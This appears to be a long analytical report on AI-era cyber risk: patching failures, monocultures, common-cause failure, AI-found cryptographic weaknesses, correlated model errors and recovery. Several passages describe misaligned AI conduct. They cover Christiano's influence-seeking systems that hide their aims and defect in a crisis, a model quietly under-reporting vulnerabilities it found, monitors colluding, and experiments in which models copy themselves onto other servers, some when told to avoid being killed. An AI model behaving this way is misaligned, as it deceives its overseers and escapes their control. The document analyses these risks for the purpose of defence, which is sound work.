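Hurried repairs may have done more visible damage in the autumn of 2026 than AI-assisted attacks did. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, list three disruptions from two weeks in November: a worldwide Microsoft outage, a halt to American air travel and a fault at the bank Chase. They write that most of these malfunctions "appear" to have come from efforts to secure systems against future attacks. They don't give the evidence for each case, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

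The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, had warned in an August letter that faster patching could itself cause problems if firms could not test changes and recover from mistakes quickly enough (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 had already shown how expensive such a mistake can be.

### What officials and executives expect

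The forecasts are much worse than what has happened so far. VandeHei and Allen spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and cybersecurity, including enthusiasts and critics of AI. All of them expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. They described 2027 as the year when cyber trouble becomes like the weather, with frequent outages that people learn to live with. Even in the best case they described, people would sometimes lose access to their bank or be unable to fly for a day.

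The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The agency went further in December, after the results from Zero Energy, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies reported that the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially poorly protected ones. The NCSC also expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027. But it warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

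The most specific forecast came from Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, which said it was managing money assuming a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. A yearly risk that high is hard to reconcile with the past thirty years, so the figure makes sense only if AI has greatly raised the odds. It may have, but there is no sign of this yet in the attacks recorded up to November.

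Some of the people making these forecasts have a commercial interest in alarming people. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter in August warning that organisations had only months to prepare. Many of the signatories sell security products or AI, and Axios noted that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. The NCSC has less of a commercial interest, and its earlier forecast of a wave of patches proved correct, but it is too early to tell whether the wave of attacks it forecast will come.

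If the comparison with weather is right, computer security in 2027 will remain a steady problem that people live with, at greater expense than now. But cyber losses have a heavy tail, so more incidents would tend to make the worst one larger too.

### Whether defenders can automate as freely as attackers

Fears about AI that finds software flaws resemble earlier fears about other tools. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that some programs have been "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities for years. These include fuzzers, like those in Google's OSS-Fuzz, and symbolic execution engines, which work out which inputs would lead a program down each of its possible paths. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but they became mainly defensive because defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the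 systems they were testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect some pain in the transition to AI. They recall that when malware first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They conclude that governments should help these organisations defend themselves, because restricting the strongest models would delay their spread by only a few months.

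Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders face a harder problem than attackers do. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), he starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's AI can try thousands of approaches and can usually detect at once whether one has worked, because the exploit runs or the malware makes contact. A failed attempt may do the attacker no harm.

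Defence rarely gives such a clear result, as Martin explains in an account of Chismon's argument. If nothing happens after a firewall change, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut employees off from the company network, the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. Someone therefore has to approve each risky change and answer for the consequences, which slows defence to human speed.

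These arguments concern different stages of defenders' work. Fuzzers helped defenders find flaws in software before or outside everyday use. At that stage defenders have the same advantages as Chismon's attacker, because a crash is a clear result and a failed test harms nobody. His objection applies later, when an organisation has to change the computers it depends on. Defenders in the toy model need both *x* and the share of machines that receive each patch to be high. Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons to expect *x* to rise, while Chismon explains why the share may stay near 60 per cent.

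An experiment by Balassone and colleagues (2025), which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite as evidence against an attackers' advantage, also supports Chismon's point. AI agents attacked and defended computers in 23 hacking contests. The defenders succeeded in patching 54 per cent of the time, while the attackers got in only 28 per cent of the time. But when the defenders also had to keep their services running, their success rate fell to 24 per cent, and the difference between the two sides was no longer significant. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches have worked together on the system that the experiment used. A contest is also a much simpler setting than a hospital.

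Fuzzers are also a weaker precedent because they only report that a program has crashed. A skilled person usually still has to work out how to exploit the flaw, get into the network and move around inside it, so fuzzers left most of the shortage of attackers in place. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra did every step, from finding the flaw to moving around inside the network.

Chismon's asymmetry is strongest for attackers who don't mind breaking things. Spies and ransomware gangs usually do, so they also have to check what their AI does on a live system, although they can move on to another victim if it makes a mistake.

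Defenders can also choose actions that are easy to undo. Chismon suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one suspicious laptop is easy to reverse, for example, while shutting down a hospital's network is not. The British government is putting £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can monitor and change them, but says they will have to invest to benefit from it. Chismon says defenders cannot yet rely on automated defence.

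### When the newest model is the attacker

Most of this reasoning assumes that defenders get new tools at least as early as attackers do. That is often true when the attackers are criminals. AI companies can give trusted defenders early access to a model, and the best models that anyone can download are roughly four to six months behind the leading ones, according to AISI. Those months give defenders time to find and fix flaws first.

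A misaligned AI could reverse this order. If a developer's newest model escapes before its release and attacks, everyone outside the company has to defend with older models. In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, which suggests how much a few months can matter. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit zero days in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

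The developer could use the new model to find flaws before anyone else does, but only if the model reports them honestly. Suppose it finds 90 of the 100 flaws in the toy model and reports 81. The developer would patch those 81 and consider the audit a great success, but there would be nine more flaws that only the new model had found, and weaker models might miss them.

Formal verification can partly replace trust in this case. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a misaligned AI cannot use a false proof to hide a flaw that the specification rules out. The AI could still leave a flaw in parts of the system that no proof covers, or attack a system whose owner has not installed the verified version.

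## Why cyber failures stay separate, and whether AI failures would

When criminals shut down one hospital, other hospitals can take its patients, and technicians from elsewhere can help rebuild its systems. An incident is much easier to survive when everything around it still works. Cyber failures have mostly stayed separate, even though almost all computers now connect to the same internet.

Cyber failures stay separate partly because attackers do not act together. Criminals cheat each other, as the leaders of the gang behind the Change Healthcare attack cheated their own partner. Governments hide their best exploits from rivals. Large groups also struggle to keep their members loyal. When the ransomware gang Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, someone published tens of thousands of its internal messages, and the gang shut down within months.

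Victims also differ from one another. Most of what the hackers learned about Ukraine's power grid would have been useless against a bank.

Finally, the people who defend a network are rarely the people attacking it, though there are exceptions. In 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of two companies that help ransomware victims, alleging that the employees had carried out ransomware attacks themselves. But such cases involve a few dishonest employees and don't turn the rest of the profession against its clients.

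### The danger of a software monoculture

Differences between victims offer less protection than they seem to, because most organisations buy the same software. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared this to a monoculture, a farm that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. At the time, Microsoft Windows had 94 per cent of the American consumer market.

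They argued that an attack can threaten a whole society by hitting something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, or by spreading from machine to machine faster than anyone can stop it. Countries know which targets are indispensable and can guard them closely. Spreading attacks are harder to stop because they pass through millions of computers whose owners know little about security. The worms Nimda and Slammer had recently spread this way, and their makers could be fairly sure what software the next machine would be running.

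A spare Windows server protects a company if the main one breaks down, but a worm that can infect one can infect both. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to require that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in any critical industry.

Variety gives attackers more ways in. Suppose attackers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a devastating flaw in any one operating system. If a whole industry uses the same system, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If half of it uses another system with unrelated flaws, the chance of losing at least half rises to 19 per cent, but the chance of losing everything falls to 1 per cent. The average loss is the same in both cases, so variety is better if the industry could recover from losing half of its computers but not from losing all of them.

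The trade group that published the report had already criticised Microsoft during the US antitrust case against it, and Geer lost his job at a security consultancy soon after publication. But Microsoft later adopted a limited form of the same idea. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist worms, and Geer spoke of "total vindication" (CIO Insight, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Vista loaded parts of the system at different memory addresses on different machines, so an exploit that relied on a fixed address would usually fail. This made copies of the same program look different to an attacker, but it did nothing about flaws that don't depend on memory addresses.

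### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest recent example of many organisations failing together was caused by a software update, not an attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st value in a list of only 20. Because the software runs in the innermost part of the operating system, where malware cannot easily switch it off, the error crashed the whole computer.

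CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing on every restart before they could download a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several systems fail together because they share a flaw or a component. Here the shared component was itself a safeguard. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Sharing a product can therefore be dangerous even if only a small fraction of computers run it, when its customers include many of the airlines, banks and hospitals that other people depend on.

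The outage was easier to repair because nobody was trying to make it worse. The customers' files were intact, but an attacker who controlled the same update could have erased them. Attackers sometimes get control of updates, as Russian intelligence did in the Sunburst attack.

### How a shared cause defeats many safeguards

Engineers often argue that a system is safe because many things would have to go wrong at once. Suppose a system has ten safeguards and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together with probability (1/10)^10, or one in ten billion.

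Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all ten safeguards, such as a faulty update. This cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.1, so all ten fail together about once in 200 times, 50 million times as often as before.

For *n* safeguards that each fail with probability *p*, where a fraction β of the failures comes from the shared cause, the probability that they all fail is roughly

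β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

Adding safeguards quickly shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 71 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 170 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 200 |

Adding safeguards after the third achieves almost nothing. Reducing the shared fraction from 5 per cent to 1 per cent helps far more, because the chance that all ten fail drops to about one in 1,000.

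The formula also treats failures as accidents. An attacker will look for the shared cause, so even one in 200 may be too optimistic.

### Cryptography as a shared foundation

Cryptography is a more complete monoculture than any operating system. Windows, Apple and Linux computers run different code, but they rely on the same few mathematical methods, because two machines can communicate securely only if both use the same one. Some of these methods keep messages secret, and others produce digital signatures, which a computer checks to confirm that a website or software update is genuine.

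The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in an advisory that "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depends on cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) gives examples such as bank logins, Wi-Fi, cars and a city's power grid. An attacker who could forge signatures on updates and deliver those updates could install software on every machine that trusted the signatures.

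In 2026 AI began to find weaknesses in this foundation. The first well-known case was HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was considering as a standard. It was meant to be safe even from quantum computers, which could break many current methods if anyone builds a large enough one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Experts had been reviewing the scheme for two years, and the researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

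HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that an attack would be possible if someone could find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid, and Claude found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the result by running the code against a weakened version of HAWK and seeing it recover keys within hours.

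The attack put no one's data at risk because nobody had deployed HAWK. Larger versions were still impractical to break, and the method does not work on lattice cryptography in general. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

RSA, by contrast, is used all over the world. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number that cryptographers had set as a challenge (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years.

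This threatens unusually short keys. Most RSA keys in use have at least 2,048 bits. By the standard formula for the best published method, factoring a key that long takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896. A faster program cannot make up that difference, but a new mathematical idea might.

The most serious news, which the public knows the least about, came on 5 December. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended.

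Neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the available clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that ordinary computers could carry out. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken if an attack on it is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still impractical.

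If the rumours are right and the attack becomes practical, changing suppliers would not help, because so many use the same curve. Switching to new cryptography would also come too late for some secrets. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read once they have the means.

The switch carries its own risk of common-cause failure. If thousands of organisations rush to install the same new code, a mistake in it could affect all of them. Soghoian fears a repeat of the upgrades before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

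Cryptographers have ways to depend less on any single method. Many browsers already combine an old method with a new one, so an eavesdropper has to break both. In 2025 NIST also chose a backup, based on different mathematics, in case its main post-quantum encryption standard fails.

### Many copies of one model

A hundred copies of one AI model will tend to make the same mistakes, unlike a hundred programmers. For example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In the early runs Claude gave up, in the false belief that nobody could do better on such a well-studied cipher. It found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best only after a researcher told it that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a push.

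But copies do not always agree. During the work on HAWK, one copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, while another pursued it and made it work. Chance and different instructions can make copies behave differently, so they are likely to share a deep bias but not every mistake.

Copies may also share aims. Human attackers who want to act together have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to keep it secret. If training gave a model an unintended aim, every copy would start out with it. Agents can already divide work, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in. But copies with the same training may still be rivals, for example if each wants a high score on its own task.

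The separation between attackers and defenders may be the hardest to preserve. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its report on the industry's open letter in August that AI companies keep building models that can both attack and defend. A company might use one such model to write its software, pay its suppliers and watch its network for intruders. If that model were misaligned, it would already have the passwords it needed, and another copy of it would be watching for suspicious behaviour.

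### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how many AI systems could fail together without any central plan. Developers train AI by searching through a huge number of possible systems and keeping the ones that perform well. Some of those systems might seek influence for its own sake, and they would have good reason to perform well in training, because developers would then keep them and give them more responsibility.

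Removing these systems would be difficult, because if developers rejected every system that visibly sought influence, they would also select for systems that were better at hiding that they sought it. Meanwhile, companies and governments would hand over more of their work to AI. Some alarming failures would occur, and people would fix the ones they noticed.

At first, an influence-seeking system would keep doing its job because it would lose its position if it misbehaved. But once society depended so heavily on AI that it could no longer recover if many systems failed at once, such a system might gain more from a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

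Christiano expected the collapse to begin during another crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would start to behave badly under the unfamiliar conditions. Their failures would make conditions even more unfamiliar for other systems, and more would fail in turn, some because they could not handle the disruption and others to take advantage of it.

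The systems would not need to communicate, as a simple example shows. Suppose a country can recover as long as 70 of its 100 essential systems are working. If one system rebels on a normal day, people replace it. If a disaster has already disabled 30, one more failure makes recovery impossible, and every influence-seeking system can work this out independently.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people could not simply take work back after delegating it to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no other way to get it done and the AI workers could stop them from trying. He added in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that people might no longer understand what was going on, because the systems would be numerous, fast and expert, and people would have automated much of the work of understanding them.

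Parts of this scenario have precedents. In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded by computer lost heavily within a few days. They were competitors with no common plan, but they held similar investments, so when some sold, prices moved against the others and forced them to sell too. Prices largely recovered by the end of the week. The episode supports Christiano's account of how failures spread, but nothing in it resembles systems that wait for a chance to take control. The most uncertain step in his argument is whether ordinary training produces such systems, and in how many places at once.

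### Treating models as insiders

Companies already have methods for dealing with insiders who could do great damage. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed applying them to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He reasoned that any capable person with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, so a company needs protection even if it has no reason to suspect malice.

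Nadella's measures are mostly ones that companies already apply to staff. The company gives each model an identity, limits what it can access, records what it does and keeps it within fixed boundaries. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules, including an emergency brake and the instruction to "trust the model the least".

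Nadella also wants developers to let customers read a model's reasoning, although he concedes that what the model writes may not match its actual reasoning. He writes that models can check one another, but that a company that relies on this may end up with "nested black boxes", one opaque system monitoring another. He therefore wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them.

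This would help even against a misaligned model, because a model without the payroll password cannot empty the payroll account. But it would help less the more the company wanted the model to do, because a model that manages a power grid, for example, needs the authority to switch things off.

Some of the usual controls also assume that insiders are different people. Banks often require one employee to request a large payment and another to approve it, because two employees are much less likely to both be dishonest than one is alone. If copies of the same model fill both roles, the second signature may add no protection. The controls could have the same weakness if that model also wrote their code.

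Nadella says he is setting aside "the hard problem of alignment", and Microsoft sells many of the security products such a system would need. His proposal is a sensible way to run AI inside one company, but whether thousands of companies would fail separately depends on how much their models have in common.

### Whether variety can restore independence

The natural response is to use different models and have them check each other. A company could have one developer's model do the work and another's review it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete, so each would have a reason to expose dangerous behaviour in another's model.

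Engineers in other industries make similar arguments in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a fault-tolerance argument, they claim that the system will stay safe when one part fails because other parts can take over. For example, each of the main flight computers on a Boeing 777 contains three different makes of processor, so a design flaw in one make should not disable the whole computer.

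Dung and Mai (2025) point out that using several layers of protection for AI helps only to the extent that the layers fail independently. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using more of them would add no protection.

An experiment reported in 1986 shows how hard it is to make failures independent. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately, and ran each on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but on over a thousand cases, two or more failed together, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Different students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

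AI models have more in common than those students did. Developers train them on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

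*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured those that made mistakes like their own, which is a serious weakness in a system where models check each other.

These results concern models from 2025 and earlier, and mostly multiple-choice questions. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so people's mistakes would be correlated too. Two models that choose the same wrong answer also wouldn't necessarily overlook the same attack. But if half of each monitor's misses came from causes it shared with other monitors, the formula for shared causes would apply with β = 0.5. Two monitors that each missed one attack in ten would both miss about one in 19, and adding more monitors could not reduce the share missed by all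 of them below one in 20.

Other evidence is more favourable to variety. In experiments on "subliminal learning", Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, though the numbers had no visible connection with owls. This worked when both models came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones, so at least one hidden way of passing on a preference seems much weaker between unrelated models.

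People can also test whether a monitor is honest. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research had one copy of GPT-4 check code that another copy had written. To stop the checker from colluding with the writer, they proposed slipping in code with backdoors they had planted themselves, so that a checker that let these through would be caught. The method works only if the checker cannot tell the planted backdoors from real ones, which becomes harder to ensure as models get better at recognising tests.

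Unintended aims might be less correlated than mistakes. Models from different developers make similar mistakes partly because they all learn about the same world, but an accident of training could give each a different goal. A model would then have little reason to protect a rival's plan, and might gain by reporting it. Even so, models with different goals could share some interests, such as preventing people from shutting them down, and they might cooperate for as long as each expected to gain more from that than from helping people.

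## Detection, recovery and working without the computer

Most victims of a cyberattack eventually get their systems back. Someone notices the intruder, and technicians remove it and restore what it damaged from copies it never reached. Everyone else works by hand until they finish. Recovery, the fourth bound on cyber harm, depends on all of these steps. For example, even a perfect backup is little use if technicians load it while the intruder is still inside the network.

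### How long intruders go unnoticed

Investigators call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the targeted attacks that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median was 146 days in 2015 and 10 days in 2023, according to Fixed Intel.

Attackers probably caused part of the long-term improvement. A ransomware gang has to contact its victim to get paid, which reveals the break-in and ends the dwell time. In the ransomware cases, 44 per cent of victims learned of the break-in from the attacker, compared with 14 per cent of victims overall. The spread of ransomware would have lowered the median dwell time even if defenders had become no better at finding intruders who keep quiet.

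Spies keep quiet because discovery ends their access. The median time before detection was 122 days, both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false pretences. Intruders who used a backdoor called Brickstorm stayed for an average of 393 days. They often put it on devices at the edge of the network that cannot run ordinary security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the backdoor routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such intruders, they can no longer see how they got in or what they took.

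Victims' own staff discovered the intrusion in 52 per cent of cases, and outsiders such as the police or other companies did in 34 per cent. Detection took a median of 9 days when staff found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider did, according to figures that ZeroHunt quotes.

These figures cover only detected intruders, so the true length of stay for patient spies could be much longer. Volt Typhoon stayed in some American networks for at least five years.

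A capable misaligned AI would probably try to stay hidden, as spies do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged that agents from February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment "against an active investigation by the company", as quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. But a company has to suspect something before it investigates, and developers have released much stronger models since.

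Defenders may also notice an attack without knowing who is behind it, as Hugging Face did. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible. A government that mistook the agents for a foreign state's hackers might retaliate against that state while the agents continued their attack.

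### How Maersk rebuilt its network

NotPetya reached the Danish shipping company Maersk on 27 June 2017. It crippled the network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* (Bekker, 2018) explains that it encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to start up, leaving the machines unusable.

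Maersk had recent backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, which check who is logging in and what each person may open. Without them, technicians could not restore the rest of the network. Maersk's roughly 150 domain controllers copied their records to one another so that any of them could replace one that failed. This protected the company against a fire or a broken disk, but NotPetya wiped almost all of them at once.

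After a frantic search, staff found one that had survived, in Ghana. A power cut had knocked it off the network just before the attack, as The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* recounts. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so it had to go by plane, as Smarter MSP also mentions. According to Andy Greenberg in *Wired*, nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so one employee flew to Nigeria and handed a hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

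Maersk took nine days to restore its login system, which its security chief later called not good enough. The company rebuilt roughly 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, according to Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*. Meanwhile, staff took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email accounts, and moved cargo without the usual software. Maersk's chairman said in 2018 that the volume of goods the company handled had fallen by only a fifth.

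Maersk recovered because, by luck, it still had an untouched copy of the records that control access to the whole company. It also had employees it could trust to carry that copy through several airports. Much of its business could run on paper and improvisation, because ships can still sail and cranes can still lift containers when the booking system is down.

Mandiant reports that ransomware gangs now look for backups and delete them before locking anything, which leaves the victim to "pay or rebuild". It advises organisations to keep offline copies and to check them in an isolated network before using them. Even then, a company that keeps three months of backups may have no clean copy if it discovers an intrusion that began four months earlier.

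A misaligned AI could not alter an unplugged backup, but it could corrupt the data before anyone copied it, or wait until someone connected the backup. A company would also find it harder than Maersk did to trust its rebuilt systems if it relied on a copy of the same model to rebuild them.

### Working on paper

Dan Geer, who led the 2003 report on software monoculture, thinks societies should keep non-digital fallbacks on purpose. In his 2018 essay *A Rubicon*, he warned again that identical spares help against accidents but not against deliberate attacks, as Maersk had found the year before. A backup that has nothing in common with the main system, such as cash or paper records, gives better protection.

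Geer also pointed out that such alternatives survive only if enough people use them. Once nearly everyone pays by phone, shops have little reason to keep handling cash. He wanted societies to accommodate people who refuse digital services, because they keep the older methods working for everyone else.

Hospitals can still work on paper, but badly. In October 2020 an attack cut the University of Vermont's hospitals off from their electronic records for almost a month. Staff had to send some cancer patients away because they could not see their treatment plans, and many younger doctors had never written orders on paper. The rise in deaths that McGlave and her colleagues found during ransomware attacks gives an idea of the harm such an outage can do.

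The evidence that utilities can work without their computers is mixed. After a cyberattack in 2015, Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand within six hours. In 2023 hackers took over equipment at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and its staff switched to manual control. But the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2016 that many American power systems lacked the manual backup that the Ukrainians had relied on.

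Airlines can check in passengers by hand but struggle to run a full schedule that way. After a ransomware attack on a supplier of check-in software in September 2025, Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, Delta cancelled some 7,000 flights, largely because its software for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes, which were too numerous for staff to handle by hand.

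In these cases, people kept essential services going for days or weeks, at a reduced level and with help from places that still had working computers. The cases are weak evidence that a whole country could do the same for months.

Few companies willingly pay for a fallback they hope never to use. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a fallback may be worth paying for even if a company or country cares only about competing. If AI accidents become routine, those that recover well could gain more from AI in the long run than those that adopted it first.

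A manual fallback is hardest to keep when AI has replaced the staff as well as the paperwork. Maersk could take bookings by hand because it still employed people who knew how to handle them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists this kind of dependence among the ways people could lose control of AI by accident. They might rely on it for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off.

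### An intruder that copies itself

To remove a human intruder, defenders close the ways in and change the stolen passwords. If the intruder is an AI, they might also have to find every computer it has copied itself to, including computers that belong to strangers.

AISI tests some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of tasks such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A real attempt needs many steps, and a model that completes each of five steps 60 per cent of the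 time completes all five only about 8 per cent of the time.

Later experiments combined these steps. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed models to break into a test server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. Both were copying Qwen, a model that anyone can download, because they had no access to their own weights.

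A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human help.

The test servers were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and a password stored where an intruder could find it. The researchers also told the model which server to attack, and each server had the powerful processors that Qwen needs. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with such processors would be the main obstacle on the real internet.

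Tests of whether models can copy themselves don't show whether they would try. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 models copied themselves in a study at Fudan University in Shanghai when researchers gave them prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025, according to Air and colleagues. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AIs had already broken into and out of computer systems, but that a full escape was still hypothetical.

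Self-copying programs are not new, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Older worms were also far smaller. Slammer was 376 bytes and hit most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes in 2003. The larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times Slammer's size, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. But Slammer could use only one flaw, so one patch stopped it, whereas an AI worm can look for a different flaw in each machine. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that researchers built a cheap AI worm that spreads without human guidance, although experts disagree about how alarming it is.

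Such a worm keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before defenders remove it. Suppose a copy tries one machine an hour, one machine in 100 is suitable, and one attempt in three on a suitable machine succeeds.

| Time before defenders remove a copy | Attempts | New copies it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 216 | 0.7 |
| 14 days | 336 | 1.1 |
| 25 days | 600 | 2.0 |

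The outbreak dies out if the dwell time is the median for intruders whom the victim's own staff discover, but the number of copies doubles with each generation if it is the median for intruders whom outsiders discover. The figure of one suitable machine in 100 is invented and probably far too high today. If only one in 10,000 were suitable, the outbreak would die out in all three cases.

### Why size might give a rogue AI away

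The best reason to expect an escaped AI to stay containable is that large models need scarce processors, a lot of electricity and money, and obtaining these leaves traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual processor use and network scanning among the signs defenders could look for.

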